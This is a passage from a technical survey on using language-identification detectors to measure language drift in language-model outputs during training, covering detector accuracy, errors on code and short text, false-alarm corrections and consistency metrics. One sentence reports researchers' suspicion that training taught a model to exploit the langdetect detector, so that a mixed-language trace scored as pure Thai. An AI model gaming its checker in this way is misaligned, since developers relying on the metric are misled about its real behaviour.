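Some differences between detectors' scores come from how they combine evidence from pieces of the text. Several older detectors use naive Bayes, which multiplies the pieces' probabilities as if they were independent. If every piece favours Spanish over Portuguese by a factor of 1.2, ten pieces give odds of about 6 to 1 and fifty give about 9,000 to 1. Overlapping character runs are not independent, so the scores tend to be too extreme on long texts. fastText averages its pieces, so repeating a sentence ten times leaves the score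 practically unchanged.

Before relying on a threshold, a developer can test the detector's calibration by hand-labelling a few hundred lines of the model's output, grouping them by detector score and counting how many of the detector's labels in each group are correct.

### How the tools compare

"fastText" can mean the classification method or one of several detectors built with it. The official detector, lid.176, recognises 176 languages and was trained on Wikipedia, the sentence collection Tatoeba and the news corpus SETimes, according to fastText's *Language identification* page. The full file is 126 MB, and a slightly less accurate compressed version is 917 kB. Meta trained another fastText detector, with about 218 languages, for its translation project No Language Left Behind (NLLB). OpenLID covers a similar number of languages and uses openly licensed training data, while GlotLID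 is designed for the widest possible coverage.

These differences affect accuracy considerably. Kargaran and colleagues compared lid.176 and GlotLID on FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated sentences. lid.176 had an F1 of 0.775 and GlotLID 0.987 across 108 languages that both detectors cover. For English on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), GlotLID had an F1 of 0.85 and OpenLID 0.43, a difference that matters for any check that counts switches to English.

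The other tools use related methods:

- CLD3 feeds the frequencies of runs of one to three characters into a small neural network. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) notes that it has many of the same strengths and weaknesses as fastText.
- langid.py is a naive Bayes classifier.
- langdetect is another statistical detector based on character runs. It samples those runs at random, so repeated checks of a short or ambiguous text can disagree unless the user fixes the random seed.
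- Lingua combines rules about alphabets with statistics on runs of up to five characters.

A developer using langdetect should fix the seed before training starts. Otherwise the same rollout could pass one check and fail the next, adding noise to the drift measure and to any reward based on it. The other tools in the table below always give the same label for the same text if the version and settings stay the same.

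| Detector | Method | Languages | Lines per second | Repeated runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lid.176 | fastText | 176 | about 11,000 for NLLB's similar model | yes |
| OpenLID-v2 | fastText | 193 | 13,123 | yes |
| GlotLID | fastText | over 1,800 | 3,127 | yes |
| CLD3 | small neural network | about 100 | 2,026 (on a different machine) | yes |
| langid.py | naive Bayes | 97 | – | yes |
| langdetect | statistical, with random sampling | at least 44 | – | only with a fixed seed |
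| Lingua | rules and character statistics | 75 | – | yes |

The speeds come from *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), which timed most of the detectors on a laptop chip. At these speeds, labeling time rarely matters for a training check. If a GRPO step produces 512 rollouts of 40 lines each, GlotLID would take about 6.5 seconds to label all 20,480 lines, and OpenLID about 1.6 seconds.

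Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also compared the accuracy of seven detectors on the 76 languages they all cover, using six combined test sets. GlotLID had the best F1, at 91.6 out of 100, followed by CLD2 (the predecessor of CLD3) at 84.7. OpenLID had 78.5, NLLB's fastText model 77.7 and CLD3 61.6. GlotLID had an advantage on some of the test text because much of its training data for smaller languages comes from Bible translations, which were also in the tests. On web text that volunteers had labelled for the new benchmark, CLD2 had an F1 of 79.3 over the 68 languages it covers, and GlotLID had 68.6 over its 96. These two scores don't establish which detector is better because they cover different sets of languages, but GlotLID's lead is less secure than the combined result suggests.

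When Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) scored detectors in *DIVERS-Bench* only on the languages each supports, langdetect had the highest average F1, at 91.3. GlotLID had 89.4, langid.py and CLD3 both had 84.6, and lid.176 had 78.5. But langdetect's task was easier because it covered only 44 languages on FLORES, compared with 198 for GlotLID. Over all the languages in the five datasets, langdetect's average fell to 41.9, compared with 77.8 for GlotLID.

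Some of the figures from Ojo and colleagues probably reflect mismatched codes as well. On the six FLORES languages with the most resources, five detectors, including lid.176 and langdetect, all had an F1 of about 83. A detector that was perfect on five languages and scored zero on the sixth would average 83.3. A mismatched code for one language is a more likely explanation than five tools all failing on the same major language.

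*Sorting the Babble in Babel* (2025) reports less favourable results for langdetect. The study compared detectors on records from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works. In one set of results, langdetect's precision ranged from 0.54 to 0.70 depending on which text it received, while fastText's ranged from 0.86 to 0.93. Their recall was almost the same, so langdetect found about as many of the texts in each language but assigned many more wrong labels. Given these errors and its random sampling, langdetect is hard to recommend when fastText is just as easy to run.

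Researchers who study language switching have mostly used fastText. Marchisio and colleagues use it to label lines. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, try Lingua first and use fastText for text that Lingua cannot identify. They start with Lingua because they consider it the most accurate tool, especially for single words, but they cite only Lingua's own repository as support.

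Developers also use detectors to select training data. Kargaran and colleagues mention lid.176 and CLD3 as filters for the web collections OSCAR and mC4, and *OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports that the FineWeb and HPLT collections rely on GlotLID and OpenLID. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used langid.py to remove stray English lines from their benchmark, much as a drift check would look for them. They had to exempt five languages, including Irish, Shona and Nigerian Pidgin, because langid.py too often mislabeled them as English.

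### Script counts and word lists

A script count is simpler than any of these classifiers. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also records which script each letter belongs to. A program can use this to calculate, for example, that 97% of the letters in a response are Korean. The method takes almost no time, needs no training data and identifies the script without error. Many languages share digits and punctuation, so the count should exclude them.

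A script count cannot distinguish languages that share a script. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026) had Llama 3 8B Instruct summarise news articles in eight languages without telling it which language to write in. They then checked the characters of every token and, separately, labelled every line with fastText. For Russian, the character check flagged 81% of tokens and fastText flagged 94% of lines as being in the wrong language. For French, fastText flagged 47% of lines, but the character check flagged only 0.24% of tokens because the wrong-language text still used Latin letters.

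Word lists can catch smaller switches. Marchisio and colleagues search each Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian or Chinese response for words from an English dictionary, which is reliable because ordinary English words stand out in those scripts. For languages in Latin script, their word check looks only for characters from other scripts, so it would detect a Chinese word in a French sentence but not an English word.

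A check against an English dictionary would flag some correct French words, because "table", "important" and "nation" are spelled the same in both languages. A shorter list of words such as "the", "and" and "with" would cause fewer false alarms but would miss English phrases that contain none of them.

Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between words, so a program must separate the words before it can label them. Chen and colleagues use different software for this step in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hebrew, then run Lingua on each word. This method covers more languages than the word checks by Marchisio and colleagues, but each label depends on a single word.

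### A language model as the judge

A developer can also ask a language model what language a text is in. In principle, the model can use context that a character-based detector ignores, for example to identify an English phrase in a German response as a quotation.

However, language models are not more accurate at identifying a text's language. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on about 15,000 samples, using simple, unoptimised prompts. On the 76 widely supported languages, GlotLID had an F1 of 93.5, GPT-5 91.8, GPT-4o 89.0 and the smaller GPT-5-mini 76.4. On African languages, GlotLID had 90.6 and GPT-5 only 66.6. Better prompts or models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, might narrow the gap, at least for major languages.

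Identifying the language of a single word is harder than identifying the language of a longer text. Marchisio and colleagues cite F1 scores of 79 to 86 for language models at finding word-level switches in mixed-language text, which they considered too low for an automatic check.

A language-model judge also needs much more compute than a fast detector. In the GRPO example above, the judge would have to process more than 600,000 additional tokens at every step (20,480 lines of 30 tokens each), whereas GlotLID can label those lines in seconds on a laptop. It is more practical to run a fast detector on everything and send only the uncertain cases to a language model. A developer could also use the judge on a small sample to look for the detector's mistakes.

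### Choosing a detector for the languages involved

The choice of method depends mainly on which language the model is likely to switch to. If a model should write Chinese but may drift into English, a script count is enough to measure the drift, and an English word list can find single English words. The same applies to Korean, Greek, Hindi or Ukrainian against English, as long as the model uses the usual script. A script count can't distinguish Hindi in Latin letters from English.

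Some languages with related scripts have distinctive characters. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, but a Japanese sentence almost always contains kana, syllabic characters that Chinese lacks. Ukrainian and Russian both use Cyrillic, but Ukrainian has letters such as "ї" and "є" that Russian does not. Looking for these characters works well on paragraphs but less well on short lines, which may contain none of them.

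Telling Spanish from Portuguese, or French from English, requires a trained classifier. GlotLID separates Spanish and Portuguese very well on full, clean sentences. In a FLORES test by Kargaran and colleagues, it wrongly labelled only ten sentences as Spanish, and seven of those were in Asturian, a close relative of Spanish spoken in northern Spain. At most three of the test's roughly one thousand Portuguese sentences were therefore mislabelled as Spanish.

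Indonesian and Malay are even closer. When Marchisio and colleagues tested models on prompts that implied the target language, the eight best models passed the line check in 92% to 97% of Indonesian responses, although their averages across all languages were around 99%. The models may have switched languages more often in Indonesian, or fastText may have labelled some correct Indonesian lines as Malay. A developer who sees such a pattern should read some of the failed responses before trying to correct the model.

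Even a newly trained classifier may not reliably distinguish Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian. Meister and colleagues trained fastText on a benchmark of regional language varieties, and it had an F1 of zero for Bosnian, Croatian and Montenegrin, probably in part because there were few training examples. A different kind of classifier, which only had to choose among the four, had an average F1 of 0.826. A developer who only needs to catch switches to English can treat all four labels as the target language.

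## Detector errors on code, mathematics, short text and mixed text

Most of the accuracy figures in the previous section come from complete sentences in a single language. A model's output also contains program code, formulas, two-word headings, lists of names and sentences that switch language halfway, and detectors tend to do worse on these. They can flag text that is in the target language (a false alarm) or pass text that has switched (a miss), and most fixes for one of these errors increase the other.

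### Code and formulas

Most programming languages take their keywords from English. A Python function inside a Korean response contains words such as "for", "if", "import" and "return", and its variables often have English names. A detector that works on runs of characters will probably label such a block English, even if every sentence around it is Korean, which causes a false alarm whenever the target language is not English. Code can also hide a real switch away from English. If the detector gives the whole response one label, a long block of code may outweigh the French sentences around it.

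LaTeX commands are mostly English words or abbreviations too, and they distort even a script count. The Korean line "따라서 `\frac{a}{b} = \frac{1}{201}` 입니다" ("therefore a/b = 1/201") has six Korean characters and ten Latin letters, so a script count rates it as 37.5% Korean, although a Korean reader would find nothing foreign in it.

A bare formula such as "x = 12" contains no evidence for any language, but a detector with a closed label set still assigns it one. The label depends on accidents of the training data, so it is hard to predict. If the check fails a response whenever one line is labeled as the wrong language, one mislabeled formula is enough to fail a correct Korean solution.

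Error rates for code and LaTeX are hard to find because researchers tend to exclude such text before running the detector. Marchisio and colleagues manually removed prompts that ask for code, equations or formats such as HTML, since detectors do worse on non-standard text. Wang and colleagues delete formulas before running langdetect. Neither paper reports how often a detector mislabels the raw text, so pass rates on the benchmark are a poor guide to the false alarms a developer should expect when training on mathematics or programming.

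### What cleaning deletes

The obvious repair is to delete code and formulas before detection, and this has to happen before any other cleaning. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues convert text to lower case, remove digits and all non-word characters, and merge the leftover spaces. They found that this made detectors more robust on non-standard text. On the Korean line above, however, the same routine would leave "frac a b frac" in place of the formula, and on code it would remove the brackets and keep the English keywords. The routine also needs testing on each script, because Python's standard pattern for word characters excludes Hindi vowel signs, so a rule based on it would delete them.

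Stripping can also remove the words that switched language. Wang and colleagues print a trace in which a model they had trained with the M-Thinker method answers a Thai probability question in a mixture of Thai, English and Chinese. Some of the foreign words are inside the dollar signs that mark mathematics in LaTeX. One fraction has "number of favorable" above the line and "total number" below it, and another formula gives the range of k as 0 to 1004, with the Chinese word 到 for "to". A rule that deletes everything between dollar signs deletes these words too. This trace would still contain plenty of English and Chinese, but one that switched only inside its formulas would pass as pure Thai.

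The same rule also deletes correct text, such as the Thai words inside the formulas in a second trace, which comes from the model that Wang and colleagues trained with their own method. A narrower rule would delete commands, symbols and single letters but keep ordinary words inside a formula. It would need a list of exceptions for names such as "sin" and "max", which mathematicians write the same way in most languages.

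Removing code blocks before language identification also removes comments and printed messages, which are natural language and which a Korean programmer may well want in Korean. If a response reaches its length limit inside a code block, the block has no closing marker. A rule that looks for the closing marker then leaves the code in, while a rule that deletes everything from the opening marker to the end of the response may remove ordinary sentences when the opening marker is a stray one.

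Wang and colleagues label lines that are empty after cleaning as "no natural language". *LanideNN* (2017) describes a detector that learned HTML as another language, and a developer could train one to recognise code or LaTeX in the same way. Both methods leave fewer lines for calculating the language score. If 37 lines of a 40-line trace are formulas, one English line among the other three lowers the score to 67%. A trace with only formulas gets no score, and Wang and colleagues leave it out of their averages. If a model learns to write more symbols and fewer words, such a check would gradually cover less of its output, so the share of excluded lines is worth logging with the score.

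### Short lines and names

Short text gives a detector few character sequences to work with. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, report that GlotLID gave the correct language a mean probability of 0.98 on FLORES sentences but 0.31 on single words. For most words, that probability was near zero. GlotLID also labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian, which was its top choice for the words "same" and "lady".

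Short inputs seem to cause more detection errors for English than for other languages. *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier* (2021) found that fastText and langid.py became especially weak at recognising English when the input was short. If the target language is Korean, a check that flags any non-Korean label will still catch an English line mislabelled as Norwegian. A check that counts only switches to English would miss that line, and so would a check whose target is Norwegian.

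The same weakness can make a program choose the wrong target language when it infers the target from the prompt. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) tested langid.py and commercial detectors on social media messages. The detectors were generally excellent on messages of ten words or more. On extremely short messages, they were 6.6 to 19.7 percentage points less accurate for messages associated with African-American English than for messages associated with white speakers. If a detector mistakes a short prompt in African-American English for another language, the check will count a correct English reply as a switch.

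Accuracy depends on the number of possible labels as well as the length of the text. The survey *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018) reports that two methods, LIGA and logLIGA, were about equally accurate on six languages. With 285 languages and 70 characters of text, LIGA's accuracy was almost 85% and logLIGA's only slightly over 60%. *Language Identification for Austronesian Languages* (2022) tested fastText on an easier task, choosing between English and one Austronesian language. From 15 characters, it found at least 95% of the samples in every Austronesian language except Tongan. These tests aren't directly comparable because they used different methods and languages, but they suggest that restricting the label set can make up for very short text. A restricted set still fails on a language the developer did not expect, such as the Chinese in the Thai trace.

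Many researchers leave short text out. Marchisio and colleagues applied fastText only to lines of more than four words and dropped prompts that call for lists, multiple-choice answers or a single word or phrase. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines of fewer than ten characters from their benchmark after noticing that many lines with conflicting labels were too short for language identification to make sense. Kargaran and colleagues discarded the shortest 35% of sentences in each language of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) before testing GlotLID. The UDHR scores in the previous section are therefore weak evidence of performance on short lines.

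A minimum length prevents some false alarms on short text, but it also makes the check miss real language switches there. In the lemon-tree solution, the four-word rule skips the English headings "Initial Investment" and "Time to Break Even" if each is on its own line. Joining a heading to the paragraph below would make the text long enough, but the detector would then probably label the combination Korean. The rule also skips long Chinese sentences if the program counts words by splitting at spaces, because each sentence then counts as one word.

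Radoła and colleagues trained a new fastText model, LiteLID-v2, on single words as well as whole sentences, with 125 labels for languages in Latin script. On text of six to ten characters, its F1 was 0.14 higher than GlotLID's, and it did no worse on longer text. The mean probability of the correct language for a single word rose from 0.31 to 0.50, which is still too low for a check that relies on individual words. Existing checks also agree less on words than on lines. The correlation between Chen and colleagues' measure of language switching and the pass rates of Marchisio and colleagues was −0.83 for lines and −0.50 for words. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to the narrower word check, but errors on single words may also contribute.

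Names are a special case of short text because they often look the same in many languages. A list of physicists in a Turkish answer may consist entirely of German, Italian and Danish surnames, so any language label for it is close to arbitrary. If the target language uses another script and the names are in Latin letters, the detector will probably raise a false alarm. Even people disagree about short text. One line that several volunteers annotated for Ortiz Suarez and colleagues read "Post a Comment" and received five different labels, including Indonesian, Vietnamese and Swahili. Deleting capitalised words to remove names would also delete every noun in German and nearly all of the English headings in the lemon-tree solution.

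### Confidence cut-offs

The benefit of labelling text "undetermined" when its score falls below a cut-off depends on the detector. In Kargaran and colleagues' tests on the UDHR, a cut-off of 0.5 reduced lid.176's false positive rate from 0.79% to 0.14% and raised its F1 from 0.566 to 0.647. The UDHR text included hundreds of languages for which lid.176 has no label, and many of its wrong labels for them had low scores. GlotLID has labels for far more languages, and on FLORES the same cut-off reduced its false positive rate from 0.42% to 0.13% but lowered its F1 from 0.917 to 0.887.

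The developer still has to decide how to score undetermined lines. Counting them as the target language misses switches that the detector was unsure about, while counting them as switches causes false alarms on formulas and names. Excluding them avoids both problems, but then the score covers only the lines the detector could identify, which may not be typical of the whole response.

### Romanised text and close relatives

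Many people write Hindi, Nepali or Arabic in Latin letters, especially online, and a model may do the same. A script count treats all such text as a switch. A trained classifier needs a separate label for the romanised form, which OpenLID lacks for both Hindi and Nepali. Even with the label, results can be poor. *MaskLID* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) reports that GlotLID correctly identified 68 of 197 sentences in romanised Nepali and 17 of 29 in romanised Hindi. These sentences came from social media, where spelling varies a lot, so a model's more regular spelling might be easier to identify. Before choosing a repair, the developer has to decide whether a Hindi answer in Latin letters is acceptable, because if it isn't, the script count already gives the right result.

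Detectors often confuse closely related languages, which share many words and character sequences, and they tend to choose the larger language. On FLORES, GlotLID labelled 1,008 of 1,012 Cantonese sentences as Mandarin, 905 Dari sentences as Iranian Persian and 693 Awadhi sentences as Hindi. Some of these errors may be due to the test set, since Kargaran and colleagues mention reported problems with FLORES that they did not investigate. If the figures are roughly right, a GlotLID check that expects Cantonese would flag nearly every correct sentence, and one that expects Mandarin would miss nearly every switch to Cantonese.

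*Short Text Language Identification for Under Resourced Languages* (2019) reports that fastText reached 93.2% and 88.6% accuracy on two test sets made for telling similar languages apart. *Improved Text Language Identification for the South African Languages* (2017) reports that its classifier, given strings of only 15 characters, identified the right language 95.2% of the time and the right language family 99.2% of the time, so most of its errors were between related languages. Merging the labels of related languages, such as Bosnian and Serbian, therefore removes most of the false alarms. But it would also hide a switch from Cantonese to Mandarin, which a user in Hong Kong would notice at once.

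### Sentences in two languages

A detector that returns one label can't report a mixture. It usually returns the language that makes up most of the text, so it misses an English phrase in a Turkish sentence. On a test set of mixed sentences compiled by Radoła and colleagues, GlotLID's label was one of the two languages 87% of the time and neither in the remaining 13%.

A detector's second-best label is not much help in identifying the second language in mixed text. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze discuss a Turkish sentence that ends with the English phrase "falling in love at a coffee shop". OpenLID ranked Turkish first, followed by North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Albanian, with English fifteenth. Because most of the sentence is Turkish, it matches languages related to Turkish better than it matches English.

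A mixed-language text can still get a high score for one language, because the score measures the detector's confidence in that language over its other labels, not the share of the text written in it. For the mixed Thai trace, langdetect returned Thai with a score of 0.9999995. Wang and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to exploit the detector, but the score is misleading whether or not they are right.

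Cutting the text into smaller pieces helps with mixtures, but short pieces are themselves hard to label. MaskLID is a compromise that looks for a second language in what remains after removing the first:

1. Label the whole sentence, for example as Turkish.
2. Score each word separately, and remove every word for which Turkish is among the most likely languages.
3. If enough text remains, label the remainder. Otherwise stop.

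After the Turkish words were removed from the coffee-shop sentence, OpenLID labelled the rest English with a score of 0.9999. GlotLID found both languages in 91 of 333 mixed Turkish and English sentences with MaskLID, and in 4 without it. For mixed romanised Nepali and English, it found both in 22 of 712 sentences with MaskLID and in none without it.

MaskLID's added sensitivity causes false alarms. Of 508 purely English sentences, GlotLID identified 486 correctly on its own and 459 with MaskLID. When Kargaran and colleagues raised the minimum length of the text left after masking from 20 to 25 bytes, or roughly five more letters, the English figure rose to 473, but the number of correct Turkish–English sentences fell from 91 to 67. With these settings, MaskLID cannot detect an isolated foreign word.

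Radoła and colleagues traced part of the problem to GlotLID, which scores single words unreliably, and replaced it with LiteLID-v2. They also wrote ILP4LID, which assigns all words to languages at once instead of removing one language at a time. It looks for the assignment with the highest total score, subject to rules such as a maximum number of languages and a penalty for each additional one. The table shows how often each method returned exactly the right set of languages.

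| Method | Mixed sentences (%) | Single-language sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, top label only | 0 | 97 |
| GlotLID, every label above 0.1 | 6 | 95 |
| GlotLID with MaskLID | 30 | 76 |
| LiteLID-v2 with MaskLID | 39 | 94 |
| LiteLID-v2 with ILP4LID, balanced settings | 54 | 88 |
| LiteLID-v2 with ILP4LID, settings for mixed text | 67 | 4 |

The last row shows that judging a detector on mixed text alone can be misleading. With those settings, ILP4LID reported two languages in almost every sentence, including those written in only one. The balanced settings are far more useful but slow, taking about 25 seconds for 80 sentences on a desktop computer. At that rate, the 20,480 lines from the GRPO step in the previous section would take nearly two hours, compared with a few seconds for GlotLID, though a developer could spread the work over many processor cores.

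These figures may not carry over to language models. The test sentences came from social media and conversations, and in the sets with word labels the second language averaged only 11 to 24 characters per sentence. A model that switches for a whole line is easier to catch. All the mixed sentences were also in Latin script. When the two languages use different scripts, counting the characters in each script is enough to detect a switch.

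### When most alarms are false

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when real switches are rare. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 responses, of which 1% have switched language, with a detector that catches 95% of switched responses (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 3% of the others. It flags 95 of the 100 responses that had switched and 297 of the 9,900 that had not. In total it flags 392 responses, or 3.9%, and only 24% of those had switched.

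A developer who reports the flagged rate as the switching rate would overstate the problem almost fourfold. If both error rates are known, it is easy to correct the figure. With true rate $t$, sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the flagged rate is $st + f(1-t)$. Solving for $t$ gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

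In the example this is (0.0392 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 0.01, the 1% assumed at the start. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction adjusts the total but does not show which of the 392 flagged responses switched language.

The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the real rate were 2% instead of 3%, the same 392 flags would imply that 2.1% of responses had switched, about twice as many. At 4%, the formula gives a negative number, which means false alarms alone would explain all the flags. The detector's sensitivity matters much less when switches are rare. If sensitivity were 85% instead of 95%, the estimate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

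A rule that fails a whole response over one flagged line makes false alarms more common. If the detector mislabels 1% of correct lines, a correct forty-line response fails 33% of the time. At 0.1% per line, it still fails 4% of the time. These figures assume that errors on different lines are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster in responses with a lot of code or many names, so fewer responses would fail, but the same kinds would fail repeatedly.

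This problem is worst for mixed text. If 1% of sentences are mixed, the table's figures for LiteLID-v2 with MaskLID imply that only about one in sixteen flagged sentences is a real mixture. This estimate is rough because the table counts a mixed sentence as an error when one of its languages is misidentified, even though the resulting flag would still be useful.

Builders of web corpora have had the same problem. Kargaran and colleagues give the example of a language that makes up 1% of the text and has a false positive rate of 1%, so that about half of the corpus collected for it is noise. In their test on FLORES, GlotLID wrongly labelled 103 Tibetan sentences as Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 91% of the sentences labelled Dzongkha were correct. When they counted each Tibetan sentence 100 times, to imitate a web with much more Tibetan than Dzongkha, that share fell to 9%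 with the same detector.

### Measuring errors on the model's own output

A detector's error rate on a published benchmark is unlikely to hold for a model's output. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained detectors for up to 1,629 languages that scored about as well on held-out text as published models with an average F1 above 90%. When they used the detectors to collect web text, human judges found that only about 5% of the labels were right for many of the smaller languages. Caswell and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of languages such as Dzongkha, and also to differences between the training text and the web, the similarity of some languages, and models too simple for the task.

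*CommonLID* found a similar pattern, with smaller differences. OpenLID's average F1 was 90.4 on the FLORES sentences and 68.0 on web text labelled by volunteers for Ortiz Suarez and colleagues. The score of NLLB's fastText model fell from 92.2 to 72.6. The two test sets cover different languages, so the drop isn't entirely due to the kind of text. Neither set resembles a reasoning trace full of formulas and half-sentences, so the same detectors could do better or worse on such traces.

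The developer therefore has to label some of the model's own responses by hand. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-language responses that the check flags, and it is best measured separately for prose, mathematics and code. If the check flags 15 of 500 target-language responses, the estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. With 392 flags in 10,000 responses, the corrected switching rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.2%. A sample of 500 may be enough to detect a large change in switching, but not to distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%.

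Sensitivity is harder to measure because switched responses are rare. In the example, the check misses only 5 of them, among 9,608 responses that it didn't flag. Instead of reading thousands of responses, the developer can translate some lines of correct responses into English and count how many of the altered responses the check flags. Real switches may be messier than these, as the Thai trace was, so the result probably overstates sensitivity.

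Both error rates can also change during training, because training changes more than the output's language. With Wang and colleagues' training method, the longest line in a French trace averaged 223 tokens, compared with 178 after training for correct answers alone. Longer lines are easier to label but can more easily contain more than one language. Other runs may produce more formulas, more code or shorter lines.

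A change in how much code a model writes can look like language drift. Suppose the true switching rate stays at 1% throughout a run, but the model begins to write more code and the false-alarm rate doubles from 3% to 6%. The check then flags 6.9% of responses instead of 3.9%. If the developer corrects this with the old false-alarm rate, the estimated switching rate is 4.2%, about four times the true rate. If the model stops writing code, the false-alarm rate can fall, and a real rise in switching may go unnoticed. Labelling a new sample whenever the flagged rate or the share of code, formulas or very short lines changes would help the developer distinguish real changes in switching from changes in false alarms.

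## From labels to a measure of drift

To follow a model through training, a developer has to combine a detector's labels into a score for each response, then combine those scores into one for each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different scores for the same text.

Suppose a model works through a Korean mathematics question in ten lines. Seven are in Korean, one is in Korean but contains a Chinese word, one is in English and one is a bare formula. The nine lines of prose have ten words each, for a total of 79 Korean words, ten English and one Chinese. If the detector makes no avoidable mistakes, it labels eight lines Korean and one English. The program assigns no language to the formula.

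### One label for the whole response

The simplest measure runs the detector once on each response and reports how often the label is right. For $N$ responses with target languages $\ell_i$ and detected languages $\hat\ell_i$, it is

$$\text{response consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat\ell_i = \ell_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example trace gets the label Korean and passes. How many smaller switches it misses can vary between languages.

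In one test by Ukarapol and colleagues, the prompt told Llama 3 8B Instruct which language to write its summaries in. The detector labeled only 0.4% of the Hindi summaries as another language when it checked each one whole, but it labeled an average of 8.6% of their lines that way. Since only 1.7% of the tokens contained non-Hindi characters, those lines were probably short, like an English sentence introducing the summary. Some may also have been Hindi lines too short for the detector to identify. In Korean the two figures were much closer (27% of summaries and 31% of lines), which suggests that most of the Korean failures were summaries written largely in another language.

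Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, the paper that introduced M-Thinker, use a rule that sounds much stricter. A text $x$ passes only if the detector finds exactly one language in it and that language is the target:

$$\text{LC}(x) = \big(|\phi(x)| = 1\big) \wedge \big(\ell \in \phi(x)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the set of languages that langdetect detects in the text. But langdetect still classifies the text as a whole, and it returned only Thai for the mixed Thai trace from Wang and colleagues. The example trace would probably pass too.

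By this rule, Zhang and colleagues report nearly 100% consistency for their models. Wang and colleagues applied the same training method to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and measured the result line by line. They found that between 80% and 92% of the reasoning was in the target language, depending on the language. The two groups started from different models, so the difference in measurement may not explain the whole gap.

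### Counting lines

The line-level pass rate (LPR) of Marchisio and colleagues is the share of responses in which every checked line is in the target language. If $R$ is the set of responses and $E_L$ the set with at least one wrong line, then

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}$$

The example trace fails because of its English line, and it would also fail if all nine lines of prose were English. The pass rate also depends on length. If every line has a 0.5% chance of being in the wrong language, 82% of forty-line responses pass but only 67% of eighty-line ones. A model that learns to write longer traces can therefore appear to drift even if it switches no more often per line. Marchisio and colleagues limited responses to 100 tokens but note that models that write less could still have an advantage.

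The share of lines in the right language is less sensitive to response length than the share of responses that pass. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) reports both measures for Llama 3 8B. Averaged over 15 languages, 36.5% of its responses passed and 39.9% of its lines were in the right language. The small gap suggests that most failed responses were almost entirely in the wrong language, although the two measures are also equal for one-line responses. The gap was wider in Hindi, where 8.0% of responses passed and 15.1% of lines were in the right language.

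Developers also have to choose between measuring a language's share of all lines pooled together and averaging its share across responses. If one response has 90 lines, all Korean, and another has ten, all English, the Korean share is 90% when pooled and 50% when averaged. Pooling gives long responses more weight, so it can hide a switch that mainly affects short ones.

The share that Wang and colleagues calculate for each trace, without the formula lines, is called step-level language consistency (SLC). With $c(s_i)$ as the label of line $s_i$, $L$ as the target language and $\bar L$ as any other language, it is

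$$\text{SLC} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c(s_i) = L]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c(s_i) \in \{L, \bar L\}]}$$

The example trace scores 8/9, or 0.89. It would score 9/10 if the program counted the formula as Korean, and 8/10 if the detector labelled the formula Catalan. Wang and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.9, so the trace passes only if the formula counts as Korean. SLC also gives every line the same weight, so a long English paragraph on one line lowers the score as much as a three-word English heading.

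The share of lines in the wrong language measures how much text is affected, but not how often the model switches. Nie and colleagues found the token where Llama 3 switched language and replaced it with the one that a version tuned on several languages would have written. This raised the average pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%, so much of the wrong-language text depended on a single token. Counting switches as well as lines would distinguish a model that often switches for a few words from one that rarely switches but then stays in the wrong language.

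### Counting words

The word-level pass rate (WPR) applies only to responses that have already passed the line check. If $E_W$ is the set of responses with a word-level error, then

$$\text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

The example trace fails the line check, so WPR excludes it. If the English line were in Korean, the trace would pass, because for Korean the word check looks only for English words and would miss the Chinese one.

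Marchisio and colleagues combine the two rates into a harmonic mean, the language confusion pass rate:

$$\text{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR}}{\text{LPR} + \text{WPR}}$$

The harmonic mean of LPR and WPR stays close to the lower of the two rates. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English. Its LPR is 1%, but its WPR is 100% because the one remaining response is entirely Arabic. The harmonic mean is 2%, whereas an ordinary average would be about 50%.

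The harmonic mean works less well for following a training run, because it can stay the same while switching gets much worse. Suppose that at the start of training, 20 of 100 Korean responses contain a stray English word, but every line still passes. LPR is 100%, WPR is 80% and their harmonic mean is 89%. Later, those 20 responses are entirely in English and the other 80 are still clean. LPR has fallen to 80% and WPR has risen to 100%, so the harmonic mean is still 89%. Logging the two rates separately would show the change.

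The target-word ratio, which Park and colleagues used to follow their Ukrainian and Korean runs, gives partial credit instead. For $W_T$ words in the target language and $W_O$ words in other languages,

$$\text{target-word ratio} = \frac{W_T}{W_T + W_O}$$

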